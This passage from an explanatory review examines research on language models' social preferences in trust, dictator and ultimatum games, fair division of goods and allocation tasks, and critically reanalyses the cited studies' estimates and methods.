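GPT-4.1's own prior did best, but only slightly better than the human one. The first row is more informative because its prior treats every share as equally likely. That prior adds no knowledge of receivers, so the correlation of 0.79 must come from the exchange GPT-4.1 had just read about. As receiver, GPT-4.1 tended to return more when an earlier receiver had returned more.

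The description of the sender also changed GPT-4.1's forecasts. It predicted a return of about 18% to a sender described as neither warm nor competent, 20% to one described as only competent, 35% to one described as only warm, and 45% to one described as both.

### Does rapport make agents invest more?

If a warm description raises expected returns, a friendly conversation might make an agent more willing to send money. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, always pairing a model with a copy of itself. They built rapport in three ways:

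- They told one copy to make friendly small talk, and the two copies exchanged three messages each. In some versions it also used humour, compliments or offers of help.
- They placed a ready-made conversation in the investor's history, such as a chat between two gaming partners, as if the investor had taken part in it.
- They used the investor's system prompt to describe the other model as, for example, a long-time collaborator or a trusted confidant. They tried this both with and without small talk.

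The partner then asked for an investment. Buyl and colleagues wrote 12 such questions and asked each with a limit of $10, $1,000 and $100,000. They divided the answer by the limit, so 0 means investing nothing and 1 means investing everything. Where the choice was between cooperating and defecting, cooperation counted as 1. These were the average scores without any rapport:

| Model | $10 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
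|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The trust-building methods mostly raised Gemini's investments and made little difference to GPT-4o's. The system prompt worked best without a conversation. At higher stakes, DeepSeek invested significantly less after rapport-building than without it. Buyl and colleagues infer that the rapport had begun to cause distrust, but they didn't test this explanation. It is plausible, since small talk followed by a request for $100,000 resembles a scam. DeepSeek's score also started high, which left more room to fall than to rise, although GPT-4o's started almost as high and showed no similar drop.

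It is also unclear how much the score measures trust. Only two of the 12 questions are ordinary trust games. The others include a plain request for a gift, a dictator game, a prisoner's dilemma and three loans with a promised 10% interest. In one question, both players can invest in a project that doubles the total and pays half to each. An investor gets every dollar back whatever the partner does, so investing everything requires no trust. DeepSeek's lower average could therefore reflect less generosity or less willingness to lend.

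Rapport affected opinions more consistently. It made the models more likely to change their answers to contested questions when the partner disagreed, even though the partner made the same arguments with and without rapport.

### Do receivers repay trust or just split the money?

*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* tested models, including ChatGPT-4, as both senders and receivers, using answers collected between November 2023 and January 2024. The models' first transfers resembled people's, but their repayments and their play over several rounds did not. As receivers, they returned money even when the researchers gave them a selfish persona or none. The share they returned barely depended on how much the sender had sent.

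A receiver might return money to repay the sender's trust, or might apply a rule about equal division that takes no account of what the sender did. There are at least two such rules. One is to give back half of whatever arrives, and the other is to make both players' final payoffs equal. Suppose only the sender starts with $10:

| Sent | Received after tripling | Returned if the receiver halves it | Returned if the receiver equalises payoffs |
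|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $12 | $6 (50%) | $3 (25%) |
| $6 | $18 | $9 (50%) | $7 (39%) |
| $10 | $30 | $15 (50%) | $15 (50%) |

A receiver who always returns the same share still returns more dollars when the sender sends more, so a rising amount is not evidence of reciprocity. Guan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, interpret it as reciprocity. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash play personas based on answers to the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. As receiver, the model returned amounts that rose roughly in proportion to the transfer, and senders got back more than they sent at most transfer sizes. A receiver who always returned half would produce the same pattern.

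A rising share isn't conclusive either, as the last column of the table shows. Giving both players $10 at the start removes the ambiguity. A receiver who equalises payoffs then always returns two thirds of the tripled money, and one who splits the tripled money evenly still returns 50%. If the share returned still rises with the transfer, neither rule can explain it, and reciprocity becomes the more likely reason.

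To see whether players return a larger percentage when they receive more, researchers need to ask how much they would return for every possible transfer. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people, includes a trust game that does this. But its summary measure is the average percentage returned, which doesn't show whether the percentage rises with the transfer.

Returning a constant share doesn't show whether a receiver is repaying trust or splitting out of habit, because a receiver might express gratitude by always returning half. Researchers could test this by adapting the random device from Kumar and colleagues' experiment, telling some receivers that the sender chose to send $6 and others that a device picked the amount. A receiver that splits out of habit would return the same amount in both cases, while one that repays trust would return more when the sender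 had chosen to take the risk. Researchers would also have to leave out any record of earlier receivers, since GPT-4.1 seems to have followed such a record. The trust game in the CoopEval benchmark can't be used for this test because both players move at the same time, so the receiver can't respond to the transfer.

In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026), the sender always invests $50 of $100, and the receiver decides how much of the resulting $150 to return. A return of $75 would suggest that the receiver is splitting the $150 evenly, and a return of $50 would equalise payoffs if the receiver started with nothing. Because the investment never varies, the answers can't show whether the receiver's return depends on how much the sender invests. The instructions also state that each player's goal is to earn more, which gives the receiver a reason to return nothing.

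Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, tested more recent models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Gemma, GLM and Qwen families. The models answered 50 times in each of seven roles across five games, including both roles in the trust game. Their answers clustered around the most common human choices and missed much of the variation among people. This result is an average over all seven roles, so a model could match the typical human sender and still differ from the typical human receiver.

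## Do agents choose equal payoffs or a larger total?

Many agents give away about half in the dictator game, perhaps because they prefer equal payoffs. But every split in that game has the same total, so an agent that maximizes only the total might also choose the even split to break the tie. To tell these motives apart, researchers need choices in which the more equal option has the smaller total.

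### How economists model the trade-off

Economists describe such preferences with a utility function, a formula that gives each outcome a score. The player picks the outcome with the highest score. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, a player who earns x while the other player earns y has this utility:

- when behind: x − α(y − x)
- when ahead: x − β(x − y)

Alpha (α) measures how much the player minds being behind, which economists often call envy. Beta (β) measures how much the player minds being ahead, or guilt. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, estimated a beta of 0.542 for Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google. An agent with that beta would score three outcomes as follows:

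| Agent's payoff | Other player's payoff | Total | Agent's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 4.58 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 5.00 |
| 9 | 3 | 12 | 5.75 |

When the agent splits 10, each unit it gives away lowers its own payoff by 1 but narrows the gap by 2, which is worth 2 × 0.542 = 1.084 to it, so it keeps giving until the payoffs are equal. With any beta below 0.5 it would give nothing, so a small difference in beta can separate an agent that looks fair from one that looks selfish. But the agent with a beta of 0.542 would also choose 9 for itself and 3 for the other player over 5 each, so the same preference looks egalitarian in one game and not in the other.

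This agent would still accept a smaller total to make payoffs more equal. While it is ahead, it would give up $1 if the other player received more than about 85 cents (0.458 ÷ 0.542), a loss of up to 15 cents per dollar. Human betas are usually about 0.2 to 0.3, according to Corazzini and colleagues. A person with a beta of 0.25 would give up $1 only if the other player received more than $3.

Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin proposed a more general model, in which utility is a weighted average of the two payoffs. Without its terms for reciprocity, it looks like this:

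- when behind: (1 − σ)x + σy
- when ahead: (1 − ρ)x + ρy

For a player who is ahead, this is the Fehr–Schmidt formula with rho (ρ) in place of beta. The difference appears when the player is behind. An inequality-averse player then has a negative sigma (σ) and dislikes any rise in the other player's payoff, while a player who cares about the total has a positive sigma and will accept being behind if the other player gains enough. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026), a theoretical paper on the prisoner's dilemma, uses a simpler version, x + αy, which gives the other player's payoff the same weight whether the player is ahead or behind. Alpha here measures altruism, not envy as in the Fehr–Schmidt formula.

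An agent that takes 9 and leaves the other player 3, rather than choosing 5 each, doesn't necessarily care about the total, because a selfish agent would do the same. Charness and Rabin used choices in which the larger total left the chooser with less. In one of them, the chooser could give both players 400, or take 375 and give the other player 750. A chooser with an alpha of 0.454, the value Corazzini and colleagues estimated for Gemma-7B, would score the unequal option at about 205 and choose 400 each. A chooser who put a weight of 10% on the other player's payoff would score it at 412.5 and choose the larger total. People split almost evenly, with 52% choosing 400 each.

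### What agents choose when the total can change

*Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?* (Leng and Yuan, 2023) provides an early estimate, which Leng and Yuan later extended to models from 2024. They had eight GPT, Llama and Mistral models choose between two pairs of payoffs, with one payoff in each pair for the chooser and one for another player. Each payoff was 0, 200, 400 or 600 points. They then used a regression to estimate how strongly the model's choices depended on which option gave it more points, which had the larger total, which had the smaller gap and which gave it a bigger advantage over the other player.

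Most models put some weight on the total payoff, and aversion to payoff gaps was generally weaker than concern for the total or for the model's own payoff. Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B were exceptions, with fairly strong aversion to gaps. Getting a bigger advantage had almost no effect. The regression recorded only which option was better on each measure, not by how much, so it can't show how much of the total a model would give up for equality.

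In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) had agents play six of Charness and Rabin's games. Their first draft, from 2023, used versions of GPT-3. The February 2026 version uses GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and a DeepSeek model, so its results mostly describe models from 2024. Each model played each game 100 times without a persona and 100 times with each of three one-sentence personas. The personas told the model that it cared only about fairness between players, only about the total payoff or only about its own payoff.

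Without a persona, GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek tended to choose the larger total, while Llama was more selfish. None of them chose much like the human participants in Charness and Rabin's original experiment, even though its results were almost certainly in their training data. When given a persona, the models followed it nearly perfectly. The main exception was a game in which the chooser could either leave both players with nothing or take 200 and give the other player 800. DeepSeek and Llama failed to choose the equal option even when told to care only about fairness. Everyone in the original experiment had also rejected the equal option.

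Horton and colleagues used a method from *General Social Agents* (2025) to find the mixture of selfish, efficient and inequality-averse agents that best reproduced the human choices. The best mixtures were 51 to 56% selfish agents, and nearly all the rest were efficient ones. Inequality-averse agents made up 10% of the mixture for GPT-4o and none of it for three of the models. In a set of two-stage games, the mixtures predicted human choices with roughly half the squared error of the models without personas. The result suggests that when the total can change, a strong taste for equality isn't needed to explain most people's choices, let alone these models' choices. However, six games are a small sample, and real people rarely care about only one thing.

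### Are agents more averse to inequality than people?

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They tested ten open models from the Mistral, Phi 4, Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and Llama 4 families and concluded that most are more averse to inequality than people are. But they used a dictator game with a fixed total, so their results can't show whether the models would accept a smaller total to make payoffs equal.

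In this version the other player can reject the offer, but the dictator then keeps the whole pot. Cook and colleagues wrote the prompt in three ways. The model advised a player called Player A, took Player A's role after reading a description of the game, or was told it was playing against the user. The table gives the approximate share offered by five of the models, calculated from the paper's regressions for prompts that didn't include a request for a reason.

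| Model | Advises Player A | Takes Player A's role | Plays against the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

OLMo 2 gave half in every version. Mistral Small 3.2 and Llama 4 Scout gave half or nearly half in at least one role but advised someone else to give almost nothing. Similarly, several models in Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum game gave away less of a user's money than of their own. Gemma 3, a later and larger model from the same family as Gemma-7B, offered nothing. But it divided the pot evenly in another game, where the second player could choose which of the two shares to take, so an even split was the best choice for a selfish first player.

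Some of the even splits may come from misunderstanding the game. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% partly by noting that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50%. Acceptance matters in the ultimatum game, but here a rejection would have left Phi 4 with everything. Cook and colleagues also found that models often cited the academic literature on these games. A model that repeats typical ultimatum offers from memory isn't necessarily averse to inequality.

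Cook and colleagues fitted the Fehr–Schmidt model to the offers, with an extra term for random variation. The model has one weight for disliking being ahead of the other player and one for disliking being behind. They couldn't fit it to Gemma 3 because its answers never varied. They publish the results as logarithms and swap the usual meanings of alpha and beta. Converted back, the weight on being ahead is between about 1.5 and 3.7 for eight of the nine remaining language models and 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick. The human averages they cite for the two weights are about 0.4 and 0.5.

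These estimates are hard to take literally. A weight above 1 means an agent would destroy its own money to reduce its lead, even if no one benefited, but no model had a chance to do that.

The fitted model also has three unknowns, the two weights and the amount of randomness, but splits of a fixed pot provide only two measurements, how quickly offers become rarer on each side of an even split. For Mistral Small 3.2, the published weights are about 2.3 for being ahead and 1.7 for being behind, but weights of 1.4 and 0.6 with half as much randomness would predict exactly the same offers. The data do support a weight above 0.5 on being ahead for those eight models, but this means only that they tended to give half instead of nothing.

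The conflict with Horton and colleagues' results is therefore smaller than it looks. In the worked example above, an agent whose beta is just over 0.5 splits a fixed sum evenly but still chooses the option with the larger total when that also gives it a higher payoff. The two research groups also tested different models, so the same models would have to play both kinds of game to show how much total payoff they would give up for equality.

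### Do agents mind being ahead more than being behind?

In Fehr and Schmidt's original estimates, people mind being behind (alpha) more than being ahead (beta). Corazzini and colleagues give typical human values of 0.6 to 1.0 for alpha and 0.2 to 0.3 for beta. Their estimates for Gemma-7B reverse the order, with an alpha of 0.454 and a beta of 0.542.

Gemma-7B played the ultimatum game 100 times for each pot from 2 to 10, with offers in whole numbers. Corazzini and colleagues estimated beta from its average offer as proposer and alpha from the lowest offer it usually accepted as responder. This method may overestimate beta, because a proposer can also offer more to avoid rejection.

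The published alpha of 0.454 doesn't fit the model's behaviour. A responder who receives a share s and would otherwise get nothing should accept only if s − α(1 − 2s) is at least zero, meaning s is at least α ÷ (1 + 2α). With that alpha, the responder should reject anything below about 24%. But Corazzini and colleagues report that Gemma-7B accepted any positive offer. Accepting 1 out of 10 requires an alpha of no more than 0.125, so the model's aversion to receiving less than the other player seems even weaker than the published estimate implies.

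*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Chen and Hansen, 2025) studied GPT-4o's choices with a design better suited to separating the two weights. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* summarises the experiment. GPT-4o played both roles in ultimatum games, trust games and prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first. The total payoff can change in some of these games. The researchers also asked GPT-4o what it expected the other player to do, which helps separate generosity from fear of rejection.

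GPT-4o differed from people mainly in its weight on being ahead, which was 0.67, compared with 0.24 in a human study that used the same games. Its weight on being behind was 0.18, compared with 0.16 for people. The people in that study also minded being ahead slightly more than being behind, although people usually mind being behind more.

The estimates by Cook and colleagues add little here. Being ahead has the larger weight in five of their nine models, but a different assumption about randomness could change which weight is larger in most of them.

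The weight on being behind determines which bad offers a player should reject. These are the lowest acceptable shares implied by the estimates above:

| Player | Weight on being behind (α) | Rejects offers below |
|---|---|---|
| People, typical values cited by Corazzini and colleagues | 0.6 to 1.0 | 27 to 33% |
| Gemma-7B, published estimate | 0.454 | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 0.18 | 13% |
| People compared with GPT-4o | 0.16 | 12% |
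| Any player who accepts 1 out of 10 | at most 0.125 | at most 10% |

Accepting low offers is efficient, because a rejection leaves both players with nothing. But it can make payoffs less equal, since a proposer who knows that the agent will accept 1 out of 10 has no selfish reason to offer more. An agent that also has a high beta does badly in both roles, because it gives away half when it decides the split and accepts very little when the other player does. If it is bargaining with a user's money, the user bears the loss in both cases.

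The Mistral 7B model in Araujo and Uhlig's study was an exception. It refused to accept less than 47% on average, which would imply an alpha of almost 8.

### Can researchers change an agent's social preferences?

The simplest method is to state the preference in the prompt. One-sentence personas worked almost perfectly in Horton and colleagues' experiment. Leng and Yuan found that personas describing a strategy, such as maximising one's own payoff, moved GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral in the expected direction, while demographic details had little effect.

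Cook and colleagues also found that detailed biographies had little effect on most models' offers. They gave seven models 60 fictional personas, each with an occupation, education, home town and other details. Differences between the personas explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but no more than 6% in any other model's. Mistral Small 3.1, for example, offered 45% when playing an accountant and justified the offer in an accountant's language. A model can therefore adopt a character's voice without changing its usual preferences.

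Another method is to disguise the game. In one version, a currency trader could offer a buyer a discount on a position worth $100,000. If the buyer refused, the trader would sell at the full price, so any discount was a gift, as in the dictator game. Neither Llama 4 model gave a discount. Cook and colleagues read the models' written reasoning, which suggests that the disguise works partly by keeping them from recalling research on dictator games. But the disguise also replaces a division between two players with a market sale, where few people would expect a trader to give money away, so the result doesn't show whether the models stopped recognising the game or applied a different norm.

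Researchers can also change the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Cook and colleagues did this in three steps:

1. They wrote pairs of currency-trading prompts that differed in only a few words. One prompt told the model to be a "rationally optimizing agent", and the other told it to be fair and equitable.
2. They recorded the activations for both prompts and calculated the difference, which they call a *control vector*.
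3. They added or subtracted multiples of this vector while the model played the ordinary dictator game.

Pushing the activations towards self-interest moved offers towards zero, and pushing towards fairness moved them towards half. Even Gemma 3 made more equal offers when the push was extreme. The vector came from prompts about currency trading but considerably affected the ordinary game, so it seems to have captured something more general than the wording of one prompt.

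*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar transfer between games. A vector derived from the dictator game raised the average investment in a trust game from 16% of the endowment to 43%, and reversing it lowered the investment to 3%. It also raised contributions in a public goods game. The vector barely changed the model's numerical answers to three reasoning puzzles, so it wasn't simply making the model name larger numbers.

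These results don't show that the vectors control inequality aversion. Giving money in the dictator game makes the payoffs more equal, but investing in the trust game or contributing to a public good increases the total. A vector that increases all three behaviors could be raising the weight on other people's payoffs. Choices like Charness and Rabin's would provide a clearer test. If pushing an agent towards fairness made it choose 400 each over 375 for itself and 750 for the other player, the vector would be increasing its dislike of unequal payoffs. If the agent chose the larger total, the vector would be increasing its concern for the other player.

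The ultimatum game raises a similar problem. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) used it to measure altruism, with Llama 3.3 70B as the responder. An altruistic responder should accept a low offer, because rejecting it would hurt the proposer, but an inequality-averse one should reject it. Making a model more altruistic could therefore make it accept more unequal payoffs. Across this game and three other tasks, Fan and colleagues found that changing the model's activations often worked better than a basic persona prompt. The advantage was smaller when the prompt included examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning.

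## How do agents divide goods among several people?

An even split is harder to define when four people inherit a house, a car and a piano than when two players divide $10, because each heir may value the items differently and nobody can cut a piano into quarters. Economists call such items *indivisible goods*. There are several definitions of a fair allocation of these goods, and they often lead to different allocations.

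### When is a division fair?

Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, give the example of a pirate who shares ten items of treasure with three others. The pirate values the trophy at $43, the diamond at $38, the radio at $32, the stone bust at $31, the basketball and the jacket at $30 each, the treasure map at $20, the necklace at $7, the silver brick at $4 and the rum barrel at $1. The ten items are worth $236 to this pirate, who receives the trophy and the jacket, together worth $73.

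An allocation is *proportional* if each of the n people gets at least 1/n of the total value, by their own valuation. If one of four people values all the goods at $236, that person must get at least $59 worth, so a share worth $73 meets this requirement.

An allocation is *envy-free* if nobody would rather have someone else's bundle. Whether our pirate feels envy depends on how the others divide the remaining $163. If the best of their bundles is the stone bust and the basketball, worth $61, our pirate feels no envy. If one of them gets the diamond, the radio and the necklace, worth $77, our pirate would rather have that bundle. When people divide all the goods, an envy-free allocation is always proportional, because a bundle worth at least as much as every other must be worth at least the average.

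Sometimes neither standard is achievable. If two people want a single diamond, one of them goes without. Researchers therefore also use weaker criteria:

- *Envy-freeness up to one good* allows envy if it would disappear after removing one item from the envied bundle. Without the necklace, the $77 bundle is worth $70, so it passes.
- *Proportionality up to one good* allows a person to fall short if adding one item they didn't get would bring them up to their proportional share. A pirate with only the $20 map would pass, since adding the trophy makes $63.
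- The *maximin share* is the most a person could guarantee by dividing the goods into bundles and then taking the worst one. The pirate's best division puts the trophy with the necklace, the silver brick and the rum barrel, worth $55, and makes the other three bundles worth $58, $61 and $62. The maximin share is therefore $55, slightly below the proportional share of $59.

All of these criteria use only a person's own values, while *equitability* compares values between people. An allocation is perfectly equitable if everyone values their own bundle equally, so equitability is the closest match to equal payoffs in the money games. An equitable allocation can still cause envy, and people can value their own bundles very differently even when nobody envies anyone else.

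### Do agents accept the shares that people accept?

Han and colleagues had models play a pirate who had already received a bundle, and their prompts did not give the models a goal. The human answers came from an earlier experiment in which 150 people, mostly in the USA and Canada, answered ten questions each. Han and colleagues gave each model the same 150 sets of questions in the same order. Some questions were about whether the share was acceptable. Others were about whether the pirate wanted to keep the bundle or swap it with someone else's, and Han and colleagues counted keeping it as judging it fair.

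The table shows how often each player judged a bundle fair. The bundles under "Maximin share" and "Proportional up to one good" fall short of a proportional share, and those in the last column cause some envy.

| Player | Envy-free | Proportional | Maximin share | Proportional up to one good | Envy-free up to one good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81% | 66% | 46% | 48% | 39% |
| Phi-4 14B | 97% | 64% | 19% | 21% | 22% |
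| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 41% | 12% | 15% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 55% | 7% | 9% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 70B version | 82% | 58% | 42% | 42% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 53% | 10% | 12% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 48% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 47% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 4% |

Most models preferred the same criteria as people but applied them much more strictly. Stronger reasoning didn't bring them closer to people. GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model, gave the same answer as its matched human 61% of the time, compared with 67% for the much smaller Phi-4 and 55% for DeepSeek-R1. Random guessing would match about 50% of the time.

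The distilled DeepSeek model appears to be the exception in resembling people, but some of that resemblance may come from inconsistency. When it saw only its own bundle, it rejected 30% of bundles worth at least half the treasure, while people accepted nearly all such bundles.

The results in the table combine two questions, whether a participant finds their own bundle acceptable and whether they would keep it if they could swap. Someone can want a better bundle without thinking their own is unfair. When people saw everyone's bundles, they called 73% of their own acceptable but kept only 31% when they could swap. GPT-5.6 Terra called 30% acceptable and kept 26%. It was therefore close to people in choosing whether to swap, but far stricter in judging whether a bundle was acceptable.

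Seeing the other bundles also affected people and the strongest models differently. Among bundles that met the proportional standard, its weaker version or the maximin share, people found 80% acceptable when they saw only their own bundle and 86% when they saw them all. GPT-5.6 Terra's acceptance rate fell from 33% to 19%. A model that accepted every proportional bundle and rejected the rest would accept a third, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did almost exactly that. When these models could see the other bundles, they often no longer accepted a proportional share.

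In one version of the swap question, players also saw how much the other pirates valued the bundles. When a swap would leave neither side worse off, the models swapped 80 to 85% of the time and people 47.5%. When a swap would help the other pirate but leave the player worse off, people swapped 17% of the time, while six of the seven models never swapped and Gemma swapped once.

The 17%, about seven swaps out of 41, is weak evidence of human kindness. The same group turned down more than half of the swaps that would have hurt nobody, so some of the generous swaps may have been careless.

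The models differed more when a swap would benefit them and hurt the other pirate. People made 72% of these swaps, and GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Phi-4 made over 99%. DeepSeek-R1 made only 35%, although it made as many mutually beneficial swaps as the other strong models. It never made a swap that left it worse off.

Han and colleagues had another model classify the written reasoning of Phi-4 and the two DeepSeek models. When these three models saw only their own bundle, they mostly checked whether they had a quarter of the total. When they could swap, they mostly considered only their own payoff, unless the allocation was already envy-free. The standard they used therefore depended largely on the question.

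Telling a model that it was generous had mixed effects. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed the most. When shown only its own bundle, it had accepted every bundle worth at least half the treasure. After being told it was generous, it accepted only 37% of them, perhaps because they left too little for the others. It also began accepting about a third of the bundles that met only the weaker standards. Replacing the pirates with siblings, competitors or refugees changed some individual results but not the overall pattern.

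Training on human answers didn't help much. After Han and colleagues trained Phi-4 on 1,190 human answers, the model answered yes every time it was shown all the bundles and asked whether its own share was acceptable. This raised its agreement with people, who usually answered yes too, but its answers no longer distinguished good shares from bad ones.

An agent with such strict standards could represent its user poorly. If no envy-free allocation exists, it may reject a compromise the user would have accepted.

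### Which allocation do agents choose for other people?

A planner who receives none of the goods has no selfish reason to prefer one allocation over another. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, put four models from 2024 in this position: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They asked each model 100 times for the fairest allocation in each of ten problems from a 2007 questionnaire by Herreiner and Puppe. In one problem, three people value four goods as follows:

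| Person | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 4 | 3 | 45 |
| B | 25 | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 45 | 52 |

These are three of the possible allocations and the share of human respondents who chose each:

| A gets | B gets | C gets | Payoffs | Total | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 and 2 | 3 | 45, 45, 45 | 135 | 33% |
| 1 | 2 and 3 | 4 | 48, 60, 52 | 160 | 28% |
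| 1 | 2 | 3 and 4 | 48, 20, 97 | 165 | 8% |

The first allocation is perfectly equitable but not envy-free, because A would rather have B's goods and C would rather have A's. The second is envy-free and gives all three people more than the first, but the first was the most popular answer among humans.

GPT-4o chose the equal allocation once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. GPT-4o and Claude most often chose the second allocation, while Llama chose the third 69% of the time. Across all ten problems, people chose an allocation with the smallest possible gap between payoffs 31% of the time, compared with 6.5 to 8.5% for the models.

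When Hosseini and Khanna gave the models a menu of four or five allocations, GPT-4o and Claude now picked the equal allocation in the problem above more than 80% of the time. GPT-4o picked it over 60% of the time in each of the five problems tested with a menu. Gemini and Llama still almost never picked it.

GPT-4o and Claude may therefore have failed to find the equal allocation rather than rejected it. The models' explanations support this, since they often described giving goods one at a time to people who valued them highly. That procedure tends to produce a large total, but it would miss the equal allocation above, in which goods 1 and 4 both go to someone other than the person who values them most. The difficulty of finding an equal allocation can't fully explain the choices of Llama and Gemini, because they didn't choose it even when it was on the menu. When the menu had only unequal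 allocations, they usually chose one of the more unequal ones.

The models' allocations also depended on how the request was worded. When Hosseini and Khanna asked for "an allocation" or the "most desirable" one instead of the fairest, all four models leaned towards the one with the largest total. Requiring the answer in a fixed format changed GPT-4o's most common allocation in three of the ten problems and Claude's in seven.

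*Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026) also found that several leading models, when told to be fair, tended to favour collective welfare over an equal distribution. Models followed a particular criterion best when it was stated as a mathematical objective without the word "fairness". When the word was included, they mixed the criterion with their own ideas of what is fair.

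### Why does the welfare leaderboard differ from chat rankings?

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested 20 models as planners who had to make a long series of decisions. In each simulation, the model assigned 50 maths or research questions, one at a time, to 12 smaller language models. If a recipient answered wrongly, the planner could assign the question again. Shi and colleagues treated each assignment as a job opportunity, so a recipient with more tasks counted as better off. They multiplied two measures to get a score:

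- *Fairness* is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each recipient got. The Gini coefficient is a standard measure of inequality, and it is zero when everyone has the same amount. A planner that divides the tasks evenly among six recipients and ignores the other six has a fairness of 0.5.
- *Efficiency* is the number of correct answers divided by their cost, which depends on how much text the recipients wrote.

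Multiplying the two prevents a planner from scoring well by ignoring one of them completely. The table compares four models with three simple rules. The scores aren't exact products of the other columns, presumably because Shi and colleagues averaged over 63 simulations.

| Planner | Fairness | Efficiency | Score | Chat rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 | |
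| Rule: choose among those with the best returns | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 | |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 | 25 |
| Rule: choose at random | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.53 | 48.2 | 24.2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | 46.8 | 18.7 | 1 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 | 2 |

The chat ranks come from Arena, a leaderboard based on which answers users prefer, and a model can write answers that people like without being good at assigning work. Shi and colleagues also found a more specific reason for the difference. The planner started with a public rating of each recipient's general ability, and the top chat models tended to keep relying on these ratings, while DeepSeek-V3 paid more attention to how well the recipients actually did.

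GPT-5 was both less fair and less efficient than DeepSeek-V3, so its low score doesn't come from valuing efficiency more.

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian orientation, meaning that they sacrifice equality for a larger total. Comparison with simple rules casts doubt on this. Choosing among the recipients with the best returns achieved an efficiency of 122, while no model exceeded 70 and 15 of the 20 scored below random assignment. The models accepted a lot of inequality but achieved little of the efficiency it made possible. Poor tracking of the recipients' results could explain this just as well as a preference for efficiency could, especially as the models saw only the three most recent rounds of history.

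The fairness measure also may not capture fairness. The recipients don't benefit from getting tasks, and a planner that treats the tasks only as work to get done has no reason to spread them evenly.

The prompt again affected the results. When Shi and colleagues limited planners to a one-sentence explanation, DeepSeek-V3's fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its efficiency rose. Promising rewards for equal distributions or threatening penalties for unequal ones raised fairness by 0.08 on average across the ten models tested, and lowered average efficiency by 6 to 7 points.

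### What happens when agents negotiate the allocation?

In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had two agents debate how a hospital should divide scarce resources among eight patients. In one example, the hospital had three intensive-care beds, two ventilators, three surgical slots, 80 hours of nursing and limited supplies of two medicines. The agents used Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, both from 2024, and had no stake in the outcome. One agent received documents describing an ethical framework. Its partner was either neutral or had instructions to discriminate by characteristics such as age, race and social class. After three rounds of proposals and criticism, each agent submitted a final allocation.

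The table shows what percentage of the worst-off patient's needs each allocation met, averaged over 50 groups of patients. The middle columns are for allocations made by the agent with the framework.

| Framework | With neutral partner | With biased partner | Biased partner's own allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: largest total benefit | 50% | 46% | 23% |
| Egalitarian: equal outcomes | 67% | 62% | 28% |
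| Rawlsian: help the worst-off most | 67% | 59% | 6% |
| Prioritarian: extra weight for the disadvantaged | 74% | 71% | 50% |
| Care ethics: attend to the vulnerable | 70% | 62% | 19% |

Chaki and colleagues argue that debate can produce a joint allocation that is fairer than either agent would have reached alone. The table doesn't establish this, because the agents submitted separate allocations that often still differed widely, and a hospital can carry out only one. The debate seems to have influenced the biased agent, whose allocations varied a lot with its partner's framework. But to tell whether debate made the agent fairer, one would have to compare these allocations with what it proposed alone.

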